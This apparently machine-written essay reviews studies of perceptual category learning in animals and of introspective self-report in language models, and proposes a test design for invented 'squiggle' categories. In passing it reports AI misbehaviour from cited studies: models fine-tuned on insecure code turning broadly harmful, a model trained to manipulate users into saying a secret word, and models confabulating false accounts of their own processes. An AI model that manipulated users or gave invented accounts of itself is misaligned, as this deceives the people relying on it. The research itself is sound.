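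The key presses probably don't explain this result. Birds and other animals required different keys only in the bird task, but other animals and vehicles required different keys only in the animal task, and the classifier separated those two groups equally well in both tasks. Poncet and colleagues conclude that the task changes the representation only where the discrimination is difficult. The same effect could occur in a squiggle experiment, because tobs and veks near the boundary are hard to tell apart.

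### Passive viewing and active sorting in monkeys

Recordings from monkeys show that a change of task can easily look like learning. For *Neural signature of the perceptual decision in the neural population responses* (2022), Dehaqani, Emadi and colleagues recorded neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, in two macaques. The monkeys saw the same pictures of bodies and other objects in two alternating kinds of block. In one kind they only had to look at the pictures, and in the other they had to sort them.

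With the noisiest pictures, a classifier using the neurons' activity was right 48 percent of the time during passive viewing, which is no better than guessing, and 57 percent during sorting. With the clearest pictures, the figures were 75 and 77 percent. The sorting figures include only trials that the monkeys got right, while the passive figures include every trial, so some of the difference may come from leaving out moments when the monkeys saw poorly or were not paying attention.

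An earlier experiment found more category information in the inferior temporal cortex after monkeys learned to categorise. But as Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhanced neural plasticity in monkey TE compared to TEO during learning*, it measured that information during passive viewing before training and during active sorting afterwards, so either the learning or the new task could have caused the increase.

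*Differences in category information processing between areas TEO and TE* (Shimizu, Katakami and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using passive viewing both before and after category training. Three monkeys kept their eyes on a small target while pictures of cats and dogs appeared behind it. They had already viewed cat and dog pictures this way for two to three months before the last pre-training recording, so mere exposure is unlikely to explain the results. After three to eight training sessions, a classifier could distinguish cats from dogs more accurately from activity in TE, the later part of the inferior temporal cortex. Its accuracy did not improve for TEO, the earlier part.

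The contrast between the two areas is less clear by another measure, the distance between the average responses to cats and dogs relative to their spread. By that measure, the categories moved apart in both areas. Training had linked dogs with a reward and cats with a delay, and Shimizu and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from areas that process reward may have contributed. Identical instructions also don't guarantee identical behaviour, because a monkey that has just learned that dogs bring a reward may go on checking for dogs when it only has to look.

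Wang and colleagues also kept the task constant, but did so by recording every day while two monkeys learned to sort blends of cats and dogs. Over the days, responses in TE to cat-like and dog-like pictures became less similar, but those in TEO did not. For one monkey, the researchers adjusted the rewards so that neither category was more attractive. However, the encoding of individual pictures improved only for the dog-like ones, and the researchers accept that the monkeys may have paid more attention to those. They also averaged over pairs from all parts of each category, so their averages do not separate a change at the boundary from a general gain.

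### Weighting that outlasts its task

The best evidence that learning can leave a lasting change in weighting comes from hearing. Luthra, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Category learning drives cortical attentional gain to diagnostic dimensions of perceptual information*, trained 95 people for five days to recognise four "aliens" by their sounds. Every sound had three chirps in a low frequency band and, at the same time, three in a high band. Only the high chirps followed a regular pattern for two of the aliens, and only the low chirps did for the other two. For every alien, loudness showed whether it was big or small.

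The researchers scanned 49 people who had learned the aliens well, on average nine days after training. Different parts of the auditory cortex respond most strongly to different frequencies, so the scans could show which band was producing more activity. While people identified aliens, activity was greater in the parts that respond most strongly to the informative band. This was also true when they judged only the alien's size, for which the bands were irrelevant. Twenty people who had learned only the sizes heard the same sounds and showed almost no such difference.

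The researchers compared sounds whose informative band was high with those whose informative band was low. A fixed preference for high frequencies would cancel out in that comparison, so the weighting must have depended on which aliens people were hearing. Learned weighting can therefore be more selective than a single multiplier for a whole dimension, which makes the hard case in the table more plausible.

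The same 49 people also listened to simple tones while deliberately attending to one band. In parts of the auditory cortex, mostly towards the side, the pattern of activity resembled the one from the alien task, but elsewhere the two patterns differed. Luthra and colleagues warn that the attention task was difficult and came at the end of a long session, when some people were tired.

The comparison with the size-only group has two other limits. The experts alternated between blocks of identifying aliens and judging sizes, so a habit from one block may have carried over to the next. They had also heard far more of the sounds. However, Luthra and colleagues note that the preference varied among the experts with how quickly and how well they had learned, though the groups in that comparison had only 16 or 17 people each.

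### A rival to perceptual change, or one form of it?

Researchers disagree about what to call a lasting change in weighting. One reason to treat it as a rival explanation is that attention can change without changing what a person or model can represent. The people in the bird experiment could separate birds from other animals all along, and the question determined whether their brain signals showed it. Firestone and Scholl list shifts of attention among their pitfalls for a similar reason. If people see more detail because they are attending to the right feature, the experiment shows something about where they direct their attention, and the rest of their vision may be unchanged.

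The case for treating changed attention as perceptual change depends on its persistence. Luthra and colleagues describe the preference for the informative band as "a stable, lasting part" of how experts represent the sounds. Folstein and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about vision, and cite earlier work in which the advantage was unchanged after several days without practice. A weighting that persists through a different task seems to qualify as a change in perception, because a person cannot easily drop it and it affects the signals available for every later judgement.

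The second argument is stronger when the weighting persists. By the rule from the first section, a model's encoding has changed if its states at the picture's positions have changed, even if we call the cause "attention". The scans of the alien experts are weaker evidence on this point than hidden states would be, because more activity in one part of the cortex does not necessarily mean that the brain represents the sounds as farther apart. Luthra and colleagues mention a stretched dimension as an alternative to their own account.

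An even gain would still only partly support the model's report. The model would be right to say that a tob and a vek look more different than they used to. But the gain would be poor support for saying that tobs and veks now look like two different kinds of thing, because two tobs that differ in bend as much as the tob and the vek do would have moved just as far apart.

### Recoding a picture with a sentence

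Liu and colleagues' prefix experiment showed that text before a picture can improve a model's states for it. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) examined what such text changes in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B, using pictures of simple coloured shapes.

They first found a direction in the hidden states for each colour and shape. For red, they averaged the states of all red objects and subtracted the average for all objects, using pictures with no text before them. They then measured how far each object's state lay along the directions for its own colour and shape. Compared with a prompt that only described the objects, the prompt "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" increased the measure for shape much more than the measure for colour. A prompt about colour did the reverse.

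A prompt could also single out one object. When the question was what lay to the left of a blue square, the late layers represented the colour and shape of that object more strongly. In earlier layers, a probe could identify which object the question was about. The probe stayed at chance when no text came before the picture, or when the text only described the objects.

Song and colleagues also tested whether these changes affected the model's answers. Adding the pattern that marks an object as relevant to a different object often changed the answer to match, in about 60 percent of cases for counting questions and nearly all cases for some other questions. When they separately froze the relevant object's states from a given layer onward, the model became less confident of the right answer. This result is harder to interpret because freezing the states prevents every later change at those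 positions, including those unrelated to colour or shape.

Neither model needs a separate selective-attention component to do this. *Adaptive stretching of representations across brain regions and deep learning model layers* (2025) reports a related result for a network that learned to judge either colour or motion, depending on the trial. The network had no explicit attention mechanism, yet its representations stretched along whichever dimension was relevant. Representations in six brain areas of monkeys performing the same task did the same.

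The measure used by Song and colleagues needs one adjustment for the squiggles. It would rise if a prompt moved every squiggle's state by the same amount along the direction for bend, even though the distances between squiggles would stay the same. A tester should therefore check how steeply a state's position along that direction rises with the squiggle's actual bend, since a steeper slope means a gain.

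### The same neutral prompt before and after training

These results suggest that the text before the picture should mention neither bend nor categories. It should in any case be the same for the trained and untrained copies. The tester could write "Here is a picture" or use no text at all. Both rules apply to any standing instructions that the software inserts at the start of a conversation. A tester who used a plain prompt before training and "Is this a tob or a vek?" afterwards would repeat the mistake of comparing passive viewing with active sorting.

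However, even with a neutral prompt, the trained model may prepare to name any squiggle it sees, because every squiggle in the imagined experiment's training data came with a name. Starting a new conversation for each picture cannot remove a tendency that training has built into the weights.

The tester therefore needs a second condition, in which the model is asked a question that doesn't depend on the category. Asking whether the squiggle is long or short would resemble the size task with the aliens, because it directs the model to a different feature of the same input. The question has to come before the picture so that it can affect the model's internal states for the picture.

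The tester should give both copies every prompt, since a question about length may weaken the representation of bend even in the untrained copy. The table shows the expected results for idealised cases, based on the gains and ratios from the eight squiggles. Each figure compares the trained copy with the untrained copy under the same prompt.

| What training has changed | Neutral prompt | Question about length | Question about category |
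|---|---|---|---|
| Even weight on bend, only when naming | gain 1, ratio 1 | gain 1, ratio 1 | gain 1.5, ratio 1 |
| Weight near the boundary, only when naming | gain 1, ratio 1 | gain 1, ratio 1 | gain 1.13, ratio 1.32 |
| Lasting, even weight on bend | gain 1.5, ratio 1 | gain 1.5, ratio 1 | gain 1.5, ratio 1 |
| Lasting stretch at the boundary | gain 1, ratio 1.5 | gain 1, ratio 1.5 | gain 1, ratio 1.5 |

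A real model may fall between these cases. If the ratio is high under the neutral prompt but drops to 1 when the question is about length, the most likely explanation is that the model prepares to name squiggles unless the prompt sets another task. The tester can check this by training another copy on the same names mixed with questions about length and position, so that a squiggle no longer predicts that the model will have to name it. If the stretch at the boundary then disappears under the neutral prompt, it came from the expectation of naming. If it remains under both prompts, it could still be a form of attention that no longer depends on the task, but in a model little would distinguish that from a changed representation.

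## When a model's account of its states is caused by those states

When a model says "this squiggle is a tob", it is describing the input, and anyone can check the claim against the picture. "Tobs and veks now look different to me" is a report about the model. Some reports are ambiguous. For example, "tobs and veks look different" could describe the squiggles, which do differ in bend, or the way the model represents them.

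A tester can compare the second kind of report with the model's hidden states. Even if they agree, the model may only be imitating human descriptions, so the tester also has to find out whether the states caused the report.

### Four conditions

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions that a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspective. The first is accuracy, because a report can depend on the state and still be false. Suppose the patterns for tobs and veks lie far apart, but the readout uses this distance with the wrong sign. The model then reports that the two look nearly identical, and would have reported a clear difference if the patterns had been close.

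The second condition, grounding, is that a different state would have led to a different description. Lindsey's example of a failure is a model that correctly calls itself a transformer only because it learned to in training. The third, internality, is that the state's influence on the description must not pass through text the model has already produced. A model that has just answered "different" to twenty pairs of tobs and veks could correctly conclude from those answers that it represents the two differently, but so could anyone else with the transcript.

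The fourth condition, metacognitive representation, requires the model to represent that it is in a state before it reports that state. Lindsey imagines an experimenter who stimulates a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and the stimulation leads it to finish with "love". The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model may not have represented itself as having a thought about love.

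Lindsey does not claim to have shown such representations directly. The indirect method is to ask the model a question whose answer the state would not produce by itself. For example, a tendency to say "love" does not directly make the model say "yes" when asked whether it notices an unusual thought.

### Concept injection

Lindsey's main experiment asks that question after planting a known pattern in the model. To get a pattern for bread, Lindsey recorded the hidden state just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for other words:

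v = h("bread") − average of h(other words).

In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected one. On injection trials, Lindsey added v, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the hidden states at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer. A second language model judged the answers. To succeed, an answer had to be coherent, report an injected thought and name the right concept. It also had to report the thought before using the concept's name, because a model that had already written the word could notice it in its own answer.

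Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials with 50 concepts, using the best injection strength and a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. It usually failed to report weak injections, and strong ones dominated its answer. After an injection of "ocean", it denied noticing anything and wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

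An injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and the injections did not produce more "yes" answers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that in other models, a general shift between answers could fully explain apparent success at yes-or-no detection. However, one of those models, Llama 3.1 8B, could identify which of ten sentences had received an injection, but only when the injection was in an early layer.

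The model also did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. A tester who asks a retrained model an open question about what has changed should expect similarly vague answers.

### Injected thoughts beside a picture

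In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) applied concept injection to six vision-language models. On each trial, the model named the main object in a picture, reported whether it detected an injected thought, and named the thought.

With a plain grey picture, Gemma-3-27B detected and named the concept, without claiming to see it, on 34.7 percent of 150 trials. It gave 3 false alarms in 972 trials. When the researchers made the same injections but asked only for the first word that came to mind, the model gave the concept's exact name 3.3 percent of the time, compared with 31.3 percent in the main task. So the injection's tendency to make the model say the word explains little of the result. No other model showed this advantage, although one could not follow the instructions for the comparison.

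Gemma's success fell to 2.7 percent when the picture showed an unrelated object. Doubling the usual injection strength raised the share of trials on which it reported the concept as visible from 22.7 to 51 percent. With a reworded prompt and no injection, it reported injected thoughts for 93 percent of pictures of objects, such as "temptation" for an apple.

These results are discouraging for tests with squiggles, because a squiggle is always in view when the model reports on it. Where the patterns are injected also matters. Patterns added at the picture's positions, where a perceptual change would appear, could make a model describe an absent object while it reported few or no injected thoughts. If changes from training behave the same way, they will affect what the model reports about squiggles, but the model may report nothing unusual about itself.

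### Removing the injection before the question

In Lindsey's main experiment, the injected pattern was still present while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first exchange of a short, prewritten conversation. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether it had detected one. The text was identical with and without an injection, so any difference in the answers had to come from the stored states of the first exchange.

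With the bare question, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. When the researchers added a document that explained how a model could use its earlier states and quoted the summary of Lindsey's paper, an injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 percent. Injections barely affected factual questions with obvious answers, but they shifted the answers to some questions that confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Injections may therefore have raised the probability of "yes" partly because they shift uncertain answers.

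The researchers also had the model choose the injected concept from a list of nine. Perfect identification would provide log₂ 9, or 3.17, bits of information, and the best prompt provided 1.66. The remaining 1.51 bits of uncertainty are equivalent to choosing between about three equally likely concepts. The model almost always identified "programming" and never identified "cats" or "bread". These figures come from the logit lens, applied two layers before the end of the network. The signal weakened in the final layers, so the model's actual answers contained less information than its states.

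In one version of the prompt, which is especially relevant to retrained models, the researchers falsely told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights to favour a concept and asked whether it detected the fine-tuning. With the same document, the model separated injection trials from control trials with 84 percent accuracy, compared with 70 percent when the prompt described the injection correctly. Its answers depended on its altered states but did not reliably indicate how those states had been altered, since it was reporting fine-tuning that had never happened.

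### Whether to report a change, and where

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce such reports. Their prompt contained ten labelled words. They injected a concept at one word or none, and the model had to answer with the altered word's label or "none". They scored only the first output position, so the model could not use its own text as a clue.

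| Model | Correct position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 percent of the time. The concepts came from the 300 that each model had located best in earlier trials, so scores for ordinary concepts would probably be lower.

The attention operation in each layer consists of many parallel units called heads. Zou and colleagues found a group of 32 heads in the middle layers that affected whether the model reported any position. One or two heads in a later layer helped select which position it reported. In one test, the researchers gave the 32 heads their outputs from an injection at one word and gave the later heads their outputs from an injection at another. The model usually named the word from the later heads' injection.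 Resetting the 32 heads to their normal outputs suppressed reports even when the later heads still carried the position.

A denial can therefore come from the part of the model that controls reporting, even though other parts contain the answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' description of the paper, removing directions associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent.

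### Eight models that could not report a change

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no such ability in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered the models' internal activity while they processed ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether their computation had changed. In matched sham trials, Ferrara asked the same question but altered nothing.

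Across 11,216 pairs of real and sham trials, the AUC was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance, and a statistical test put any advantage below 0.15 percentage points. Yet in the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the interventions' strength, a probe on the hidden states detected the interventions with 95.8 and 75.0 percent accuracy. A model that Ferrara fine-tuned to report such interventions classified all 100 real and all 100 sham trials correctly, so the test could detect accurate reporting. One other model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer was lower after real interventions (AUC 0.647).

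Zou and colleagues used models with only 4 to 12 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't explain why their results were so different. They chose the layer, strength and concepts that worked best for each model, and told it which ten words to consider. Ferrara used several kinds and strengths of intervention and asked a much more general question. Both sets of results suggest that small models can report some changes under favourable conditions but usually fail otherwise. If a retrained model denies that anything has changed, that is therefore weak evidence that its representation is the same.

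### Ratings that follow the question

A tester might instead ask for a number, such as a rating from 0 to 9 of how different a tob and a vek look. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, examined ratings of this kind for four states they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They trained a probe for each state in eight models, then asked for ratings at every turn of 100 conversations per model.

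The ratings were only weakly related to the probe's score for the reply just before the question. In the cases with a reliable positive association, the score explained an average of 2.0 percent of the variation in the ratings. The score at the position where the model began its answer explained 13.6 percent. By then the question had shifted the score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much.

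Ratings also didn't reliably distinguish one state from another. A rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, when chance would give about 8. A more sensitive comparison found that ratings were slightly more associated with their own probes than with others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating was much more closely associated with the probe for interest than with the one for wellbeing (0.77 against 0.10). Models' ratings of themselves also resembled their ratings of the user. Larger models were no better at matching a rating to its own probe.

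Adding a probe's direction to the hidden states moved the rating the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the ratings were not arbitrary. They partly meet the grounding condition but are still poor measurements. For the squiggles, a tester should also ask how much two squiggles differ in length, and check that changes in the states for bend affect the bend rating rather than the length rating. When the picture comes first, the question cannot disturb the states at the picture's positions, but the model may still base its rating on the disturbed states that follow.

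### Cause or privileged access

Researchers disagree about how much a causal link proves. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) require only that an introspective report be accurate and that the state it describes help to cause it. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem and describe its creative process. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done, and they concluded that it was imitating human writers. They then asked whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, was high or low. Gemini correctly judged from the style of its own answers that the temperature was low, and they accept this as a minimal case of introspection.

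*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this standard is too easy to meet. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can now correctly report that they have a fever, and the fever helped cause the report, but they learned about it by reading the thermometer, as anyone else in the room could. Song and colleagues call a process introspective only if it is more reliable than any process available to an outsider that needs no more computation.

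They tested four models on the temperature task. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature after writing a factual one, whatever the real setting was. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models given the same text. On this evidence, Gemini's correct answer would not count as introspection.

The stricter definition may be too demanding when the tester can read the model's hidden states. Calculating the distance between two squiggles' states takes little more computation than showing the model the squiggles, so the model's report could hardly be both more reliable and less computationally demanding. A fairer comparison is with an observer who sees only text. The tester could describe the training to a second model, show it the trained model's answers, and ask it to predict whether tobs and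 veks have moved apart in the trained model's hidden states. If the prediction is as accurate as the trained model's own report, the report adds nothing.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that concept injection gives a model private information but doubt that the model recognises it as a change in its states. They added trials in which they injected nothing and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported injected thoughts on these trials too. When the researchers offered "altered input" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. The models may therefore detect only that something is unusual, a mechanism that Lindsey also considers possible. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) similarly argue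 that detection does not depend on which concept the researcher injected.

Singh and colleagues add that better discrimination would not establish introspection, because a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state became unusually large could be very accurate without representing anything about the state. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an unusual internal change is introspection, provided that the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the state. Much of this dispute is about what "introspection" should mean, but the practical problem for the squiggles is the same under either definition. A signal that something is unusual does not identify the change as two categories moving apart, and after training there may be no such signal, because the later layers have adapted to the new states.

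### No copy of the former states

The word "now" in "tobs and veks now look different" also implies something about how the model represented squiggles in the past. Training overwrites the weights that produced those earlier states, and the model cannot access the old weights even if the tester saved a checkpoint.

Two models could end training with identical weights but different histories. The patterns for tobs and veks might have started close together and moved apart in the first model, but been far apart from the start in the second. A model's answer depends on its weights, its prompt and random sampling, so given the same prompt, both models would be equally likely to report a change, though the report would be true only of the first.

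Real training may leave traces of what it changed, so a model might be able to report a change correctly. Without such traces, the model has to combine information about its present state with an assumption about its past, such as that untrained models are poor at distinguishing squiggles. That assumption could come from any text it has processed.

Concept injection avoids this problem because it leaves the weights unchanged, so they still reflect what is normal for the prompt. The model can also draw on earlier states preserved in the same conversation, whereas nothing preserves its states from before fine-tuning. In another experiment, Lindsey forced a model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" before the forced answer, the model more often accepted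 the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting it after the forced answer had no similar effect. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier states.

### Models that describe their training

*Tell me about yourself* (2025), by Betley, Bao and colleagues, seems to provide a counterexample. They fine-tuned models to behave in a certain way without describing the behaviour, and the models could then describe it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of the cases, in which models learned to prefer risky gambles, to write insecure code, or to get a user to say a secret word. In one question, the model was told that researchers had fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and was asked which way it thought that was.

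The question already includes the fact that something changed, so the model only has to describe its present preference. It can answer "risky" without any information about whether it used to be cautious.

Bozoukov and colleagues also found that very little training was enough. They used an adapter, a small addition to the weights, that could shift one layer's hidden states along only a single direction. The models then described themselves correctly in 56 to 100 percent of answers, depending on the task. When the researchers replaced the adapter with one fixed pattern added to the hidden states, the models were correct in 61 to 100 percent of answers. A pattern that makes a model favour risk may also make it favour the word "risky", much as stimulation produced the word "love" in Lindsey's example. These reports are accurate and grounded, but they may fail the fourth condition.

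A fixed pattern could not produce categorical perception in the layer where it is added. If v is the pattern, and hᵢ and hⱼ are the states for two squiggles, then

(hᵢ + v) − (hⱼ + v) = hᵢ − hⱼ,

so the distance between them stays the same. The stretching of a category boundary has to depend on the squiggle. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) notes that self-description gets worse when a trained behaviour appears only after a certain trigger. A change that affects only squiggles might be hard to describe for the same reason.

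Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, followed self-descriptions through two changes. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, which made the models harmful in many other ways, then trained them again on correct examples. After each stage, they scored the models' answers for harmfulness and asked the models to rate themselves. The averages, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

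| Training | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79, but after the corrective trivia training, the self-ratings fell much further than the harmfulness did. Some of that gap may exist because the researchers scored only the most harmful of ten answers to each question. A model that gives harmful answers to most questions may call itself evil as just another harmful answer, without describing its own state.

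Each version of the model in this experiment rated its present self, and the researchers compared the ratings, so no model had to report a change. This is a sensible method when a model doesn't compare itself with an earlier version. A tester can ask the trained and untrained copies the same question about how different two squiggles look, leave out the word "now", and calculate the change from their answers.

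Another solution is to train a model to describe the change. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned many models in known ways and used them to train an adapter. When the adapter is added to a new fine-tuned model, that model describes how it has changed. Because the adapter was trained on many known changes, it may supply the reference point that the fine-tuned model lacks. *Imprint Reader* (2026) uses a separate system to describe factual and behavioural changes from the weight updates, so its descriptions are external measurements of the model.

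Training a model to report on itself can also change what it is reporting on. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data, and revised their predictions when their behaviour changed. But *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that such training also changes the behaviour the model is learning to predict. A tester who adds a reporting adapter would therefore have to measure the distances between squiggles again.

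### Familiar and temporary, or new and lasting

The concepts in the injection experiments were familiar ones that already had names, and Lindsey's method obtained each concept's pattern by using its name in a prompt. The model had learned to turn such patterns into words long before the experiment. A newly learned category has only the name that training has just given it, and the model has had no practice describing how its members differ from those of another category. The experiments with newly trained words showed that a model may describe such a name fluently without any change in how it processes its old inputs.

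The injections also added only a temporary pattern to the model's states, whereas a learned boundary is a lasting change in the distances between states for different inputs. The studies of trained behaviour did involve lasting changes, but these were changes in what models chose or wrote, which words such as "risky" and "insecure" could already describe. None of these experiments asked a model whether its states for two kinds of input had moved apart and then compared the answer with the measured distances.

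## The full argument and a worked test design

A philosophical argument about how learning a category changes experience has a structure that suits the squiggles well. In *The Contents of Visual Experience* (2010), Susanna Siegel imagines someone who has never seen a pine tree and is hired to cut down all the pines in a mixed grove. Someone else points out which trees are pines, and after some weeks the novice can spot them immediately. Siegel holds that the novice's visual experience of the pines has changed. She concludes that people can see a tree as a pine, rather than seeing only colours and shapes and judging that they belong to a pine.

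### Four premises about a pine tree

Connolly, in *Perceptual Learning and the Contents of Perception*, quotes the argument in full. It compares a person's experience of the same trees before and after learning. Each experience has a visual part, along with whatever else the person feels or thinks at the time. In plainer words, the premises are:

- The overall experience after learning differs from the earlier one in what it is like to have it.
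- If the overall experiences differ in this way, so do their visual parts.
- If the visual parts differ in this way, they differ in content.
- If they differ in content, they differ in what kind of thing they represent the trees as being.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* uses "content" to mean the conditions under which an experience is accurate. Siegel's *How Can We Discover the Contents of Experience?* (2007) gives the example of a bowl of wax cherries. If vision represents only colours and shapes, a person fooled by the bowl has an accurate experience but a false belief. If vision can represent cherries, the experience itself is an illusion. Siegel thinks we cannot decide between these views by introspection, because both fit how the bowl looks. She uses introspection only to notice that two experiences differ, then compares possible explanations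 of the difference.

### Judgement, feeling and attention

Siegel uses a hologram example to answer the objection that the trees look the same as before and the expert has only gained a belief, such as the belief that this kind of tree is familiar. In the example, someone tells the expert that an elaborate hologram has replaced the forest, so the expert no longer believes that any trees are there. Intuitively, the scene could still look exactly as the forest did, so the belief cannot explain the difference. Siegel also rejects the idea that the expert merely entertains the thought without believing it, because the change does not seem to require any extra mental episode.

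Robinson (2014) answers in *Concept Acquisition and Experiential Change* that a feeling of familiarity is neither a belief nor a thought. A person could still have the feeling after learning about the hologram, and could still make a cautious judgement such as "here's a familiar look". This shows that Siegel has not ruled out every alternative, but it does not show that the visual experience stays the same. Robinson also points out that a novice could probably pick out a pine from two spruces. If so, the trees looked different from each other before the novice learned to recognise them, which is a good reason to measure a model before teaching it anything.

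Richard Price made a different objection in 2009. People who have learned to recognise pines attend to the features that distinguish them, such as the colour or thickness of the bark, and this could change how the trees look without any representation of pines as such. Connolly thinks attention shifts before people can recognise pines. On this account, learners try out ways of attending to the trees, more or less at random, and keep the ones that help. The new pattern of attention gives the pines a new look, which helps people learn to recognise them. Someone could therefore see the new look before being able to recognise a pine. Learners may also be unaware of what caused the new look. People who sort day-old chicks by sex train for years, and Connolly describes them as wholly unaware of how their attention has changed.

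One could also accept that the visual experiences differ but argue that the difference is a raw feeling that represents nothing, so their content is the same. Philosophers still disagree about whether perception represents kinds of thing.

Speaks (2006), in *Which properties can be part of the content of experience?*, sets out an argument against Siegel's conclusion based on learning from words alone. It starts from the claim that telling someone a tree is a eucalyptus would not change what it is like to see it. If experiences that are alike in this respect have the same content, the person still does not see the tree as a eucalyptus. Speaks rejects the assumption about content, but a team can test a similar claim about models, that text about tobs and veks without pictures should not change how a model represents squiggles.

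### The argument restated for a model

For a model, each claim about experience has to become a claim about processing.

| Siegel's premise | Counterpart for the squiggles | Can a tester measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| The overall experience has changed | The trained copy responds to squiggles differently from the untouched copy | Yes, from answers and hidden states |
| The visual part has changed | The states at the pictures' positions have changed, as well as those after them | Yes, by comparing the copies |
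| The content has changed | The new states carry different information, and later layers use it | Partly, from distances and by exchanging states |
| The new content concerns kinds of thing | The change follows the boundary between tobs and veks | Partly, from matched pairs |
| The change is in what the experience is like | None | No |

Siegel can start from the difference in experience because people usually agree that it exists, even when they disagree about how to explain it. But the test is meant to explain a model's statement that squiggles look different, so a tester cannot use that statement as a starting point.

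Matched pairs can show that the representation has stretched at the category boundary. But a scale of bend that is stretched in the middle may still represent only bend, and someone who shares Connolly's view could say that the model has merely found a better way to register it. The measurements would not settle that dispute. They could test Connolly's claim about the order of events, because a team can save checkpoints throughout training and see whether the states for tobs and veks move apart before the model can name new squiggles. (Training adjusts a model's weights in response to its errors, not at random, so the result would say little about people.)

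### Six copies of one model

The following design combines existing methods, and no published study appears to have run all of it. Shahgir and colleagues taught models names and measured their hidden states, but without matched pairs. Cacioli used matched pairs but did not train any models. Laubrock exchanged states between checkpoints, but used texts that had no physical scale.

The team draws 200 basic squiggles and redraws each one with eight amounts of bend. It spaces these amounts so that the untouched model distinguishes every neighbouring pair equally well, and places the boundary between the fourth and fifth. The team uses half of the basic squiggles for training and the other half to test transfer to unseen shapes. It then prepares six copies of the model.

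| Copy | Training | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | None | Differences that existed from the start |
| Pictures only | Squiggles, with questions about their place on the page | Practice with the pictures |
| Names, encoder frozen | Squiggles with correct names, while the image encoder and connector stay fixed | Learning names without a change in the encoder |
| Categories | The same pictures and names, with the whole model free to change | This is the copy under test |
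| Shuffled names | Squiggles with "tob" or "vek" assigned to each picture at random | Practice at naming without a category |
| Text only | Written claims that squiggles have come to look like two kinds of thing | Learning to make the report |

The pictures-only copy matters because people can learn perceptually from mere exposure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* (2017) notes. The copy with shuffled names matters because training on a narrow set of examples leaves readable traces in a model's hidden states, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports. The trained copy will therefore almost certainly differ from the untouched one, so the team has to show that learning the categories produced a change that training on shuffled names did not.

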